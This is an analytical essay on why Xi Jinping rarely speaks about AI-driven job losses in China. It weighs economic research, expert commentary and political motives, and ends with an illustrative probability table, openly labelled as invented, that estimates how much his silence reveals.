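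Xi could accept this research without changing his diagnosis of unemployment. In *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, Zhang and Li (2025) recommend better matching of people to jobs and faster reform of education and vocational training, which are the remedies he already favours. In June 2026 Zhang said that AI was leading employers worldwide to hire fewer beginners rather than lay off existing staff in large numbers, according to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). If Xi is watching for mass layoffs, this pattern would give him little reason to worry.

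The academic evidence is also unsettled enough to justify waiting. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li and Wang, August 2026) reviews that evidence and finds that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether firms actually adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, how firms reorganise and the institutions around them. Li and Wang still wanted better measures of adoption and more research on young people and entry-level jobs. The General Office also asked for research on the long-term effects. Xi may therefore have heard the warnings and not know what to make of them, which is far more plausible than that nobody told him.

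### Reasons to expect little lasting loss

An optimist in Beijing could cite respectable research on AI and jobs. Chen, Gao and Yu (2024) review earlier work in *人工智能如何改变企业对劳动力的需求？* and report that most studies find AI both replaces and creates jobs, with similar findings for China. *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳* uses the annual reports of listed Chinese companies to measure how far each had adopted AI. It finds that companies that used AI more employed more people, mainly because they became more productive and competitive and then expanded.

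The gain appeared only where lower prices brought in many more customers and the technology was good and suited to the business. It was also partly offset by job losses at companies in the same industry that didn't adopt AI. Suppose an adopter grows from 1,000 employees to 1,100 by taking orders from three rivals, and the rivals cut a total of 150 jobs. A study of adopters would count a gain of 100 jobs, although the industry had lost 50. A minister who visited only successful AI companies could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI was adding jobs overall.

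There is also an ideological case for optimism. Yang, whose 2024 study sorts Xi's remarks on AI by theme, argues that capitalists use AI to take away workers' right to work, while in China it serves the people and frees them from tedious chores. Yang says this view is implicit in Xi's thinking, though Xi doesn't put it that way in the passages Yang quotes. A leader who believed it would expect the Party to be able to prevent serious harm. He might also find it awkward to admit that AI was doing to Chinese workers what Marxists say it does under capitalism.

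Xi might also expect modest losses because he doesn't expect AI to become generally intelligent soon. The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about this. Kristy Loke thought China means to win through adoption rather than a race to AGI, which would fit with an economy that still needs most of its workers. Johanna Costigan saw tacit support for AGI and put more weight on the phrase "paradigm shift", which Xi applied to scientific research and which foreign AI researchers use for leaps in capability. Toner noticed that the readout had hardly changed even as the technology had. She thought the leaders didn't want to focus on newer issues such as AGI in front of an outside audience, and perhaps not in their own thinking either.

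All three readings rest largely on one short summary from April 2025, and none includes a conclusion about employment. Even Costigan's leaves that question open, because a government could welcome AGI for science without considering its effect on wages. So the forum offers little support for the idea that Xi expects machines to do most work, but it doesn't rule it out.

Several economists think optimism would be a mistake. Bai, Zhu and Luo compared AI with the technologies of the first three industrial revolutions and concluded that it is different in kind because it can teach itself. If they are right, Xi's comparison of AI with steam and electricity is a poor guide to its effect on employment. Yuen Yuen Ang told Bloomberg that technology will reduce jobs in China, including jobs for educated people, at least in the coming years. Her reason, according to The Straits Times, is that the new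 economy can't grow fast enough to replace the old one soon.

Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit is less sure how AI will affect employment. Xu says in 联合早报 that higher productivity both replaces workers and lets firms expand, and the balance depends on new demand. Cars put coachmen out of work but created demand for long-distance travel, and it isn't yet clear what people will want more of because of AI. Xu also warns of a "paradox of thrift". A company that cuts its wage bill by 10 million yuan becomes more profitable, but if every company does this, customers have less to spend and all the companies may sell less. Demand in China is already weak, which Xi has described as a problem, so this risk should concern him even if he is hopeful about AI in the long run.

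Xi's silence is hard to reconcile with confidence that AI will be good for jobs. An optimistic message would be popular with China's new graduates, and the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, gave one in March 2026 when she said the government was working to use AI to create jobs, according to The Indian Express. Xi has promised good jobs from new quality productive forces, but in his main speeches on AI he hasn't said that the technology will create more work than it destroys. He might think that reassurance from the top would only draw attention to the fear of job loss, but if he expected AI to add jobs, he would probably have said so by now.

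### Reasons to keep quiet

State media have been fairly open about AI's effect on jobs, and Xi would presumably have restrained them if he wanted to hide the problem from the public. On 8 April 2025, less than three weeks before Xi's second study session on AI, China Daily reported the fall in recruitment in exposed occupations. During the legislature's meeting in March 2026, the state broadcaster showed two executives of state-owned companies who expected AI to bring huge restructuring at their firms. By then, a vice-minister had called pressure on jobs "inevitable".

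A warning from Xi would have more effect than one from a lower official, because officials act on what he says. A mayor considering a permit for driverless taxis may ask for a report if a vice-minister mentions job losses, but has good reason to postpone the permit if Xi mentions them. Hundreds of other mayors would have the same reason, and Xi would then have slowed AI across the country without ordering anyone to. The General Office's guidelines carry less of this risk, since they call for caution mainly in labour-intensive industries.

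Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, supports this explanation most directly. She told Reuters in March 2026 that advancing AI adoption and capability "appears to be a higher policy priority" than dealing with possible displacement in advance. She cited the new five-year plan and the officials promoting it, who stressed the jobs AI would create. Since the October guidelines, the government has done more to address displacement in advance than it did when she spoke. But it still encourages firms to adopt AI, and Xi still hasn't mentioned the losses.

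Competition with the United States gives Xi a strong motive to say little about job losses. Paul Triolo, a former US government official who now advises companies on China, argued in the DigiChina forum that Xi called for home-made chips and software because the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat. A leader who thought that way might accept job losses and see no benefit in drawing attention to them. In February 2026 Triolo told Bloomberg that Beijing is aware AI could have "major societal impacts", and that high youth unemployment would make another wave of displacement harder to handle. He was describing the government in general, so his remark is better evidence that senior officials know about the risk than that Xi is worried about it.

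Xi's statements on safety partly count against this explanation. Scott Singer called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns as of April 2025, and that phrase could also have made officials hesitate. However, a government can deal with most safety risks while adoption continues, and it is harder to do the same with job losses. Xi may be willing to mention the dangers he thinks engineers and regulators can fix.

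He also has no remedy for permanent job loss that fits his principles. Alicia Garcia-Herrero thinks China will need a universal basic income, but that is close to the welfarism Xi rejects. If he said publicly that AI would permanently put many people out of work, officials and economists would ask how those people would live, and Cai has already given an answer that Xi would dislike. This motive for silence is an inference, and it applies only if Xi is worried about such job loss.

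### Leaving it to the ministries

The labour ministry, the planning agency and the cabinet have all worked on AI and jobs, so Xi may see no need to say much about the subject himself. He gave the general instruction in 2024, when he asked for employment impact assessments. Much of the remaining work concerns timing and detail. Chen Bo, for example, wants the government to slow displacement, and labour officials are better placed than Xi to decide how slowly a bank should replace its clerks.

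But Xi usually still talks about subjects that ministries handle. Seven government departments, led by the internet regulator, issued rules for generative AI in 2023, as Cai notes, and Xi still discussed laws, ethics and emergency plans for AI two years later. His employment speech also covered unpaid wages, injury insurance and subsidised posts. Delegation explains why he hasn't described a buffer period for dismissed workers, but it doesn't explain as well why he didn't mention AI at all when he listed the long-term pressures on employment.

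If Xi said nothing about AI and jobs while the government made choices that only the top leadership could settle, lack of interest in detail could hardly be the reason. Xu thinks the government might eventually issue guidance on company layoffs. Firm limits on dismissals would bring the goals of stable employment and rapid AI adoption into conflict, and the ministries responsible for each would probably disagree. Financing pensions from something other than wages would be an even larger decision.

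Xi's reluctance to slow AI adoption and his habit of leaving details to the cabinet explain how little he says about job loss better together than separately. Neither shows how many jobs he thinks are at risk, because a leader who expected AI to eliminate 5 per cent of jobs might keep quiet for the same reasons as one who expected it to eliminate half.

### How much silence is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Xi expects heavy, lasting job losses and that he doesn't. Imagine 100 leaders in his position, 50 of them worried and 50 not. If 45 of the unworried leaders and 40 of the worried ones would avoid the subject, 85 are silent altogether. Of those 85, 40 are worried, so

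chance that a silent leader is worried = 40 ÷ (40 + 45) = 47 per cent.

Xi's silence would then lower the reader's estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent. The table shows how that estimate changes with the number of worried leaders who would keep quiet. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Worried leaders who stay silent (of 50) | Unworried leaders who stay silent (of 50) | Chance that a silent leader is worried |
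|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 25 | 45 | 36% |
| 10 | 45 | 18% |

The last row might fit a prime minister who takes opposition questions every week and would struggle to avoid the subject of job loss for years. Xi faces no such questioning, and he has the motives for reticence already described. One of the first two rows therefore probably fits him better, so his silence is almost no evidence of the economic impact he expects.

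In ten of the AI texts examined earlier, Xi leaves employment out or discusses it separately. These texts are not independent evidence of whether he is worried, because the speeches share drafters, set phrases and a division of subjects between ministries. If they were independent, and each had the strength shown in the second row, together they would cut the chance that he is worried from 50 to about 24 per cent. But if Xi or his staff decided once to keep the topics apart, the ten omissions reflect a single choice, and the estimate should stay near 47 per cent.

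Xi's silence on job loss is more informative in some speeches than in others. A leader worried about job loss could easily leave it out of a speech on chips and laboratories. He would have found it harder to give the May 2024 speech, in which Xi blamed digital transformation only for worsening the mismatch between workers and jobs. The third row may be a fair guide to that speech, which would lower the chance that he was worried at the time to roughly a third. The speech is weaker evidence of what he thinks now, after two more years of progress in AI.

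If Xi raised the subject, observers would probably learn more than they have from his silence. On the second row's figures, ten worried leaders and five unworried ones would speak up, so a leader who spoke would have a two-in-three chance of being worried. What he said would matter more than the fact that he had spoken, because leaders of both kinds could promise that AI will create new jobs, but an unworried one would have little reason to say that some old jobs will not return.
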